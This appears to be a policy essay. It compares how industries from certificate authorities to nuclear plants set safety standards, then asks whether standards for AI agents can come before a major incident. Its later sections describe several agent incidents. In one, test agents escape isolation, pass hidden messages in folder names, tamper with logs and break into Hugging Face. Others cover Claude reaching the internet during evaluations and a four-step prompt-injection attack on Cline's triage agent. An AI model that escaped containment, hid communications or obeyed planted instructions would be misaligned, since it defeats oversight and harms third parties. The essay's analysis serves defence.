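The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate authorities and browser makers, adopted its Baseline Requirements on 22 November 2011. The breach may have hurried the vote, but it didn't start the drafting. *Ballot 62* (CA/Browser Forum, 2011) shows that members were voting on draft 50, and a participant quoted in the Forum's announcement (CA/Browser Forum, 2011) calls the work a "multiyear effort".

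The CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements For Publicly Trusted Certificates 1.0* (2011) covers identity checks, certificate authorities' own security, and audits. By its own terms, the requirements weren't mandatory until makers of software such as browsers adopted and enforced them. *Updating Mozilla's CA Certificate Policy in regards to CABForum BRs* (Wilson, 2012) proposed that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, do so. In the same discussion, Stephen Schultze objected that the Forum made decisions behind closed doors and that outside companies could do part of an authority's work without an audit by a qualified auditor. Eddy Nigg, who founded the authority StartCom and had endorsed the ballot that adopted the requirements, replied that it was better to start somewhere than to spend another year talking. Chrome and Firefox later stopped trusting StartCom because it had issued backdated certificates.

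The best evidence of improvement is *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*, in which Kumar, Wang and colleagues checked certificates against the Forum's rules and an older technical standard. The share with errors fell from 12.4% of those issued in 2012 to 0.02% in 2017. Much of this fall reflects the growth of a few careful issuers, since three organisations had signed 80% of the certificates then in use. But the number of faulty certificates also fell, from 287,454 to 23,207, while the total issued rose from 2.3 million to 102 million.

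These errors are mostly faults in the file itself, such as a missing field. The test can't show whether an authority checked who owned the website, so it gives little evidence about forgery. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues, 2017) states that authorities still issued certificates wrongly several times a year. SSLMate, which sells certificate services, lists false certificates for Google and Yahoo that an Indian government authority issued in 2014.

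Google also deserves some of the credit for the improvement. It responded to such incidents by requiring public logs of certificates (Korzhitskii and Carlsson, 2020, *Characterizing the Root Landscape of Certificate Transparency Logs*), which anyone can search for forgeries. Some of the Forum's own rules may not work well. It later required authorities to respect a list in which a website's owner names the authorities allowed to issue its certificates. *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)* (Fotouhi Tehrani, Hiesgen and colleagues, 2024) argues that this safeguard is flawed.

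### Nuclear operators

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission recommended strict federal standards and told the industry to police standards of its own as well. In December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described how it worked around 2010:

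1. Every two years a team of about 20 spent two weeks at each site. About two-thirds of the team were on loan from other utilities.
2. INPO graded the site from 1 (best) to 5.
3. Once a year INPO's president revealed every grade to the 26 utilities' chief executives in a closed room. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 triggered a shutdown.
4. The utilities' mutual insurer saw the grades and charged well-rated sites less. A utility that left INPO risked losing its cover.

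INPO has no legal authority, and it took years to earn respect. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down. INPO criticised the plant's managers so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, and after that other utilities took INPO seriously.

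The oil spill commission thinks INPO "does appear to have helped". It reports far fewer emergency reactor shutdowns and a sixfold drop since the 1980s in what it calls collective radiation accident rates. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* also treats INPO as successful self-regulation. But the government tightened its own rules over the same period. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* stresses regulation and enforcement, and *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* credits the NRC's reforms. Every American plant answered to both INPO and a stricter regulator, so the safety record doesn't show how much each contributed.

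Critics mainly object to INPO's secrecy. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), by Congress's auditors, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's inspections in place of its own. But in 1982 the NRC had cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. Because INPO had already warned the industry privately, the NRC also didn't publish a safety notice in about 12 cases over two years.

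An anti-nuclear group later obtained confidential INPO reports from 1992 and 1993. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, the group said the NRC's public reports mentioned fewer than half the shortcomings INPO had found. Some of the shortcomings may not have broken any rule, since INPO's standards go beyond the legal minimum. INPO officials told GAO that publicity would make utilities defensive and less candid.

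### Payment cards

In January 2000 a thief who had failed to extort money from CD Universe, an online music shop, published some of its customers' card numbers. Visa began its own security programme the next year. In December 2004 the main card networks combined their separate rules into one standard, PCI DSS. It binds merchants by contract. The networks can fine the banks that process card payments, and those banks can pass the fines on to the merchant or drop it.

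After a 2005 break-in at the payment processor CardSystems exposed up to 40 million card accounts, the card networks Visa and American Express announced that they would stop letting it handle their cards.

Large thefts continued, including from companies that had passed their assessments. Heartland, another processor, lost data on roughly 130 million cards in 2008. The retailer Target lost 40 million card numbers in 2013, shortly after assessors had certified it. Defenders of the standard reply that investigators have never found a breached company that was fully compliant at the time. That claim is hard to test, because an investigator who searches a large company after a theft will nearly always find some lapse. Fraud figures are also a poor test of the standard, because chips made cards harder to copy whether or not shops stored the numbers safely.

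### Consumer devices

In 2016 malicious software called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and video recorders by trying about 60 factory-set username and password pairs. Its operators used the devices to flood other computers with traffic. On 21 October an attack on Dyn, a company that directs internet traffic, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach.

The UK government published a voluntary code of practice with 13 guidelines in 2018, and ETSI turned it into a European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. A UK law made three of the guidelines compulsory from 29 April 2024. Companies may not sell devices with a shared default password that is easy to guess. They must also give people a way to report flaws and say how long they will provide security updates.

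The password rule would have blocked Mirai's original method. There is little evidence yet that it has reduced attacks, and there may never be much. Older devices remain in use, attack traffic comes from countries without such a law, and newer malicious software also spreads through flaws unrelated to passwords.

### Two standards that came first

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. NIST asked for replacement designs in December 2016, and cryptographers spent years publicly trying to break them. In 2022 researchers broke a finalist, Rainbow, in a weekend on a laptop, and another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour. NIST published three standards in August 2024.

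No publicly known quantum computer can carry out Shor's attack on real encryption, so nobody can measure how much harm the standards have prevented. But the open competition did eliminate two weak designs before companies relied on them. The standards may still have come too late for some data, because a spy agency can record encrypted messages now and read them once it has such a computer.

Biologists worried about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, before it had hurt anyone. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger. The riskiest permitted work would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement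 into guidelines in June 1976. A scientist who ignored them could lose NIH funding, as Martin Cline of UCLA did after trying gene therapy on two patients without the required approval.

No known outbreak has come from this research, but that is weak evidence that the guidelines prevented one, because the research may have carried little risk anyway. NIH began relaxing the guidelines within a few years because the experiments looked less dangerous than the biologists had feared.

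### Someone who can shut companies out

Browser makers, card networks and NIH could each withhold something that rule-breakers needed. Device makers faced no such enforcer before the UK law. Shops could have refused to stock insecure cameras, but they generally didn't.

Offshore oil drilling shows how standards can weaken without such a party. The American Petroleum Institute wrote the industry's standards and was also its chief lobbyist. An industry representative told the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling that the standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator". The institute also resisted compulsory safety management systems for years. The US government required them only in 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster and almost two decades after the UK adopted a similar approach. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore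 was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both.

Exclusion also harms third parties. Removing DigiNotar disrupted Dutch government services, as IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reported. ENISA suggested that an authority like Comodo, which had about a quarter of the market and suffered a similar attack in March 2011, might be too large to remove. Browser makers later partly solved this problem by withdrawing trust gradually. Google announced in 2017 that Chrome would do this with Symantec, one of the largest authorities, after losing confidence in it, which gave websites time to switch.

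Standards can spread without the threat of exclusion if they are easy to follow or a law seems likely. Chrome turned on a draft of the new encryption by default in April 2024, before NIST had finished the standard. Most biotechnology companies that took no NIH money said they would follow the guidelines anyway, while Congress was considering legislation.

### Damage that spreads to the whole industry

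After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry hardly expanded for three decades, so every utility had a reason to care about the worst-run plant. Airlines had a similar reason to care about each other's safety in the 1950s, when only 20% of Americans were willing to fly. By 1991 major accidents had fallen from 14 or 15 a year to four or five, although there were at least ten times as many flights.

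The makers of the cameras that Mirai took over had much less to fear than nuclear plant operators. Their customers' cameras kept working, the damage fell on strangers, and the industry didn't found anything like INPO. Website certificates are an intermediate case. One careless certificate authority endangers every website, but a website gains little by choosing a careful authority, because a forger can still get a certificate from a careless one. The pressure on authorities therefore had to come from browser makers.

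A shared reputation isn't enough by itself. Oil companies had one too, but they created nothing like INPO between 1996 and 2009, when drillers in the Gulf of Mexico lost control of wells 79 times. The chemical industry started a programme called Responsible Care after a leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984. Its American association can expel members that don't comply, though the oil spill commission cites research suggesting that pressure from other executives mattered more. King and Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members.

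### A threat known in advance

Shor's result showed cryptographers which kinds of encryption a quantum computer would break and why, so NIST could test replacements before anyone had built a machine capable of it. Understanding a threat precisely makes a standard much easier to write, but it doesn't make companies act. Security researchers had warned about default passwords long before the Mirai botnet exploited them. DigiNotar had a still clearer warning, because a breach at Comodo, another certificate authority, had produced forged certificates three months before intruders entered DigiNotar's network, and the intruders in each case left the same phrase behind.

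The biologists at Asilomar had to guess which experiments were dangerous. They could still act early because containment protects against many different accidents, and because the NIH could loosen the rules as it learned more.

### Few enough people to agree

INPO could gather every chief executive in its industry in one room, and the Asilomar meeting included many of the leading scientists in its field. But standards can also be enforced in a large industry. PCI DSS applies to millions of merchants, and hundreds of authorities issue web certificates, but a handful of card networks and browser makers could enforce the rules. Device makers were just as scattered and had no comparable gatekeepers.

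A large membership makes small offenders easy to miss. Kumar and colleagues found that 48% of the organisations issuing certificates made errors in at least a tenth of the certificates they issued. These were mostly small issuers, and the main public forum for such problems seldom discussed them.

Voluntary programmes can also fail when only a few firms take part. In 2004 the US financial regulator let a few large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The regulator's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

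The US Navy set up SUBSAFE, a certification system for submarine safety, 54 days after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. The Navy had been losing about one submarine every three years outside combat, and it has lost none that SUBSAFE certified. Although the Navy is a single organisation, the officers who approve designs and enforce the rules are separate from those responsible for cost and schedule, so it can keep its own unsafe submarines out of service.

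### How far to trust the comparison

The cases that come to mind will exaggerate how often harm comes before standards, because people remember disasters and the standards that followed them, while few people write the history of a problem that an industry fixed early. Even when an early fix is well known, it is hard to prove that it prevented harm. People still argue about whether the repairs made before the year 2000 prevented widespread computer failures or were mostly unnecessary.

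Whether a standard came before or after serious harm also depends on which date one chooses. The certificate rules were in draft years before DigiNotar's breach, and Visa had its own programme before the card networks agreed on PCI DSS. The exclusions of StartCom as a certificate issuer and CardSystems as a card processor, which showed that someone would enforce the rules, came later still.

Six cases can't establish which conditions are necessary, because they differ in too many other ways and the conditions come from the same cases that seem to support them. The oil spill commission was looking for a model that oil companies could copy, which may have led it to judge INPO more favourably. Its evidence against purely voluntary schemes is stronger, because it includes failures from several industries. In 2008, for example, a dam holding coal ash collapsed in Tennessee and released more than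 a billion gallons, after the federal environmental regulator had deferred to the power companies' own voluntary plan.

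## Can standards for AI agents be set before a major incident?

If the Hugging Face break-in counts as a major incident, it's already too late to set standards first for agents in training and testing, because the most detailed guidance for laboratories came out three months afterwards. Agent products haven't clearly caused harm on that scale, so standards for them could still come first. But an earlier standard prevents an incident only if it contains something the company didn't already know. In three incidents with detailed public accounts, the companies mostly knew what to do or could have looked it up.

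### Guidance and incidents, side by side

| Period | Guidance | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| June–August 2025 | Willison's "lethal trifecta"; White House plan asks NIST to cover AI incidents; NIST proposes control overlays | Replit, Amazon Q, Nx |
| October–December 2025 | Meta's Rule of Two; UK warning on prompt injection; OWASP's list | Cline opens an agent with shell access to strangers |
| January–March 2026 | Singapore's framework; NIST's identity concept paper | Unauthorised release of Cline; Anthropic's fourth case |
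| April–June 2026 | Allied guidance; NIST's incident workshop; Frontier Model Forum's brief | PocketOS; Anthropic's first three cases begin; OpenAI's agents get online |
| July 2026 | Open Secure AI Alliance forms | Hugging Face; AISI's test |
| August–September 2026 | SAFE draft; White House Accord | OpenAI's research model gets limited internet access |
| October–December 2026 | Ten practices; identity tenets; CISA's advice on attacks by agents | WorkOS |

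Before July 2026, most guidance explained how to build or adopt an agent safely. Meta's Rule of Two, for example, turns the lethal trifecta into a design rule. An agent without human supervision should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted text, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating outside. Guidance issued after the break-in deals more with what a company should do, and whom it should tell, once an agent has broken its limits. Kerravala (2026) reports in *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat* that the alliance introduced SAFE, along with open-source security tools, at the Black Hat conference. This was two weeks after OpenAI admitted its agents' role in the break-in.

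The later documents were less of a reaction to the break-in than they appear from their dates. ExecutiveGov traces the ten practices to a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and to NIST's workshop in May 2026. NIST had started before the break-in, though the break-in may have sped up the work or changed its content.

### Three incidents, four familiar practices

| Practice | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three cases | Cline |
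|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on network access | In place, but agents got out through a permitted service | Intended, but nobody checked | Neither public account mentions any |
| Isolation | In place, but agents broke out of it | Intended, but the internet was open | The agent shared storage with the release process |
| Narrow credentials | Many tests shared one | Not the cause | Keys for test releases could also publish normal ones |
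| Monitoring and response | Staff saw warnings but let testing continue | No live monitoring of the logs | A report went unanswered for 39 days |

Cline is the clearest case. On 21 December 2025 the company set up Claude to sort the bug reports that people file on its public GitHub page. Anyone with an account could file one, and Claude could run shell commands while handling it. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, compares this to giving every GitHub user shell access. An attack could work as follows:

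1. The attacker files a bug report whose title tells Claude to install a software package.
2. Claude installs it, and the package runs the attacker's code.
3. The code fills the storage that Cline's nightly release process also uses, which pushes out the genuine files, and leaves altered ones in their place.
4. The nightly process loads the altered files, and the attacker takes the keys for publishing Cline.

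Twelve days before Cline set up a vulnerable process, OWASP advised developers to distrust outside text and limit an agent's tools. Adnan Khan, who found the flaw, writes in *Clinejection* that the security company Aikido had publicly described the exact misconfiguration. Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January, but Cline acted only when he published his findings on 9 February. It then removed the process within 30 minutes.

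During the clean-up, staff deleted the wrong key. An anonymous emailer told Khan that Cline's keys still worked. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced them all. On 17 February someone used the key that should have been deleted to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw. It stayed up for about eight hours and did no known harm.

Rizwan writes that the individual techniques weren't new but the combination was. This is partly right, since GitHub had changed its storage rules a month before Cline set up the agent, and the change made step 3 much faster. But Cline could have stopped the attack at step 2 by not giving the agent a shell, without knowing anything about GitHub's storage. Cline also didn't answer a precise report about its own product, so a general standard probably wouldn't have helped.

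Anthropic's cases also look like a failure to apply known practices. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but it did, and neither company knew. Claude didn't need to find a new flaw to reach the internet. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Six months before the earliest case, it had released a sandbox that restricts network access for Claude Code. A standard might still have helped by settling which company had to check the isolation, although a contract could have done that too.

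OpenAI's case is more mixed. Its network controls stopped an agent that tried to reach the internet directly on 9 July. The agent then got out through the internal package service, where agents had found previously unknown flaws that no standard could have listed. The shared credential was a more familiar mistake, and agents had used it to gain administrator access in June. But OpenAI removed it from new tests on 5 and 6 July and agents escaped again within days, so narrower credentials wouldn't have been enough.

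The evidence of poor adoption is stronger for monitoring. OpenAI already had software that read its agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had used it mainly on internal coding work. The company estimates that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Nobody has independently checked that estimate, and an alert helps only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on.

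### How new was the October guidance?

Much of the advice issued after these incidents predates them. The first practice in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), on technical controls, has ten items. Nine cite NIST's general cybersecurity framework (2024) or its guide to incident response (2025). The other item advises telling agents clearly which systems are within the scope of their task. Anthropic thinks an instruction like that would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

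A citation shows only that an older document contains a related control. Nobody would have learned from NIST's framework that agents might leave each other messages in folder names, as OpenAI's agents did.

The October document may also have gaps. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running. Those tasks, 22% of the test, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Removing tasks that can't be solved might have prevented much of the trouble, but none of the ten items on technical controls mentions it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, agents also need to be trained not to try to break out, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably enough to write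 it into a standard.

### What the public accounts leave open

METR investigated only the period from 26 June to 13 July, so its account, the main independent one, doesn't cover the warnings in May or why they led to no wider response. Anthropic doesn't say who had agreed to close the internet connection. In Cline's case, Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly release process from 31 January, before he made the flaw public. Someone may have stolen the keys by then, but nobody has established who took them or whether the same person published the altered version.

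The role of training is even harder to judge from outside. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded a model for probing its surroundings, and that this behaviour increased during one training run. According to The Decoder, METR says that to establish causes, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Without that access, outsiders can't tell whether a standard for training would have made a difference.

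### Arguments for waiting

Adam Thierer argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that companies should be free to experiment by default and that society can deal with most problems as they arise. Methods for securing agents are still changing. When Claude Code launched in February 2025, it asked a person to approve every command, and by August 2026 a classifier made those decisions by default on several paid plans. But a standard can specify a result and leave the method open. NIST, NSA and CISA expect new techniques to change how companies carry out the practices they recommend, so those practices mostly describe aims. This makes them last longer but harder to test.

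Early standards can also preserve a poor design. The economist Paul David made this argument in 1985 about the QWERTY keyboard, which he thought had survived because typists had already learned it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for a better layout was weak. Waiting to set a standard doesn't prevent this, because companies may settle on a design without a formal one. MCP, for example, spread quickly even though its first version had no standard method of authorisation.

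Large companies may also write the rules to suit themselves. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. This is a real danger here because the companies that signed the White House Accord plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies support. But without a standard, the same companies choose the defaults themselves. NIST's open consultations at least let customers and smaller companies object.

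Competition law also limits what rivals can agree on. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel tubing for electrical wires had packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic tubing out of a widely used code. The US Supreme Court ruled against them. Justice William Brennan wrote that a product standard is implicitly "an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products". He also wrote that safety standards can help competition if they rest on expert judgement and the process guards against bias. AI companies could probably defend a shared test of whether a sandbox protects a password, but an agreement to delay their products would be harder to defend because it would restrict what customers can buy.

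### Arguments for acting early

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a new technology is easy to change while its harms are still hard to foresee, but slow and expensive to change once they are clear. This dilemma is a reason against both rushing and waiting. But people had foreseen much of what went wrong in the three incidents, so ignorance is a weaker excuse for waiting here. Collingridge recommended choices that are easy to reverse. A sandbox that is on by default fits that advice, since a company can loosen it later if it proves too strict.

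Tightening a default later is harder, because customers come to depend on the looser one. Windows XP came out in 2001 with a firewall that users had to turn on. In 2003 the Blaster worm infected huge numbers of Windows computers. Microsoft turned the firewall on by default in an update the next year, and some programs stopped working until users made exceptions for them. CISA's *Secure by Design* guidance of 2023 urged software makers to ship products with safe settings, so that customers don't have to secure the products themselves, and to explain the risks of loosening those settings.

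Claude Code's sandbox reduced interruptions, so users would have less reason to disable it. The common objection that people switch off protections that get in their way may apply to a badly designed sandbox.

### What a standard can settle now

A standard is easiest to write when two testers would get the same result and the result doesn't depend on how clever an attacker is. Several parts of agent security come close to this:

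- **Logging.** A tester can have an agent take an action, then check whether a record exists where the agent can't change it. Agents in the Hugging Face case tried to tamper with their records, but OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use.
- **Agent identity.** A tester can check that each agent has its own credential and that the credential expires. Not all of NIST's tenets are achievable yet, so a standard could start with those that companies can already meet.
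- **Incident reporting.** A deadline works for any design of agent. NIST, NSA and CISA have defined both an incident and a near miss. They list severity scores as future work, but companies can start reporting before anyone agrees on a scale.
- **Isolation by default.** A fake key and a forbidden address are enough for a basic test, which should also cover any service the sandbox permits, because OpenAI's agents got out through one. It would still miss unknown flaws, which is a reason to require more than one barrier. OpenAI now uses two separate layers of network isolation for its riskiest work.

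A pass mark for resistance to prompt injection differs from one for a car crash test because attackers adapt and look for the agent's weakest point. Suppose an agent always resists 99 of the 100 attacks in a test and always fails against the other. Its measured failure rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds that one attack will succeed every time.

Something similar happened when Khan tested his attack on a copy of Cline's setup. The model was Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest attack success rate in Gray Swan's contest, at 0.5%. It followed his planted instruction in every attempt, although he doesn't say how many he made.

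If the attacks in a test are public, developers can train their models to resist those particular attacks. Testers can keep the attacks secret and replace them regularly, but then scores from different years may not be comparable. For now, a standard could require companies to commission attacks by outside testers and publish the methods and results, without setting a pass mark.

### Who could shut out an unsafe agent?

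Browser makers could enforce rules on certificate authorities because they could stop accepting an authority's certificates. Several kinds of company have some similar power over agents.

| Candidate | What it could withhold | Closest case so far |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Access to the AI model | Anthropic cut most of the coding product Windsurf's direct access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy it |
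| Code-hosting sites and package registries | Accounts and downloads | npm removed the altered Nx packages, and PyPI, a similar registry, removed the one Claude published |
| App stores and extension marketplaces | A listing | No well-documented removal of an agent for weak safeguards |
| Cloud hosts | Computing power | No well-documented removal of an agent for weak safeguards |
| Websites and apps | Access to their services | Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 to keep Comet from shopping through customers' accounts; Signal blocked screenshots after Muse read a message |

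None of these companies has clearly shut out a legitimate agent product for failing a security standard. The registries removed harmful packages, not the agents involved. Anthropic's decision about Windsurf was commercial. Amazon did raise security concerns about Comet, but it also has its own shopping assistant to protect.

Model providers are the most promising candidates because there are few of them and most agents need a model. But they also sell agents, so if Anthropic cut off a rival to Claude Code for having a weak sandbox, the rival could plausibly complain that the real motive was competition. A published standard and an outside tester would make such a decision easier to defend. Even then, the rival could switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

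Code-hosting sites and registries have less of a conflict of interest when they set rules for all their users. GitHub could, for instance, refuse to run any agent that can both use a shell and read reports from strangers. That would have blocked Cline's setup whichever model it used. But GitHub isn't entirely neutral either, because it belongs to Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

An agent still under test is much harder to shut out. OpenAI ran the test, controlled the package service and developed the model that broke into Hugging Face. Test suppliers such as Irregular have some power, since they could refuse to start a test until both sides had checked the network. The White House Accord calls for outside auditors but doesn't give them the power to stop a test.
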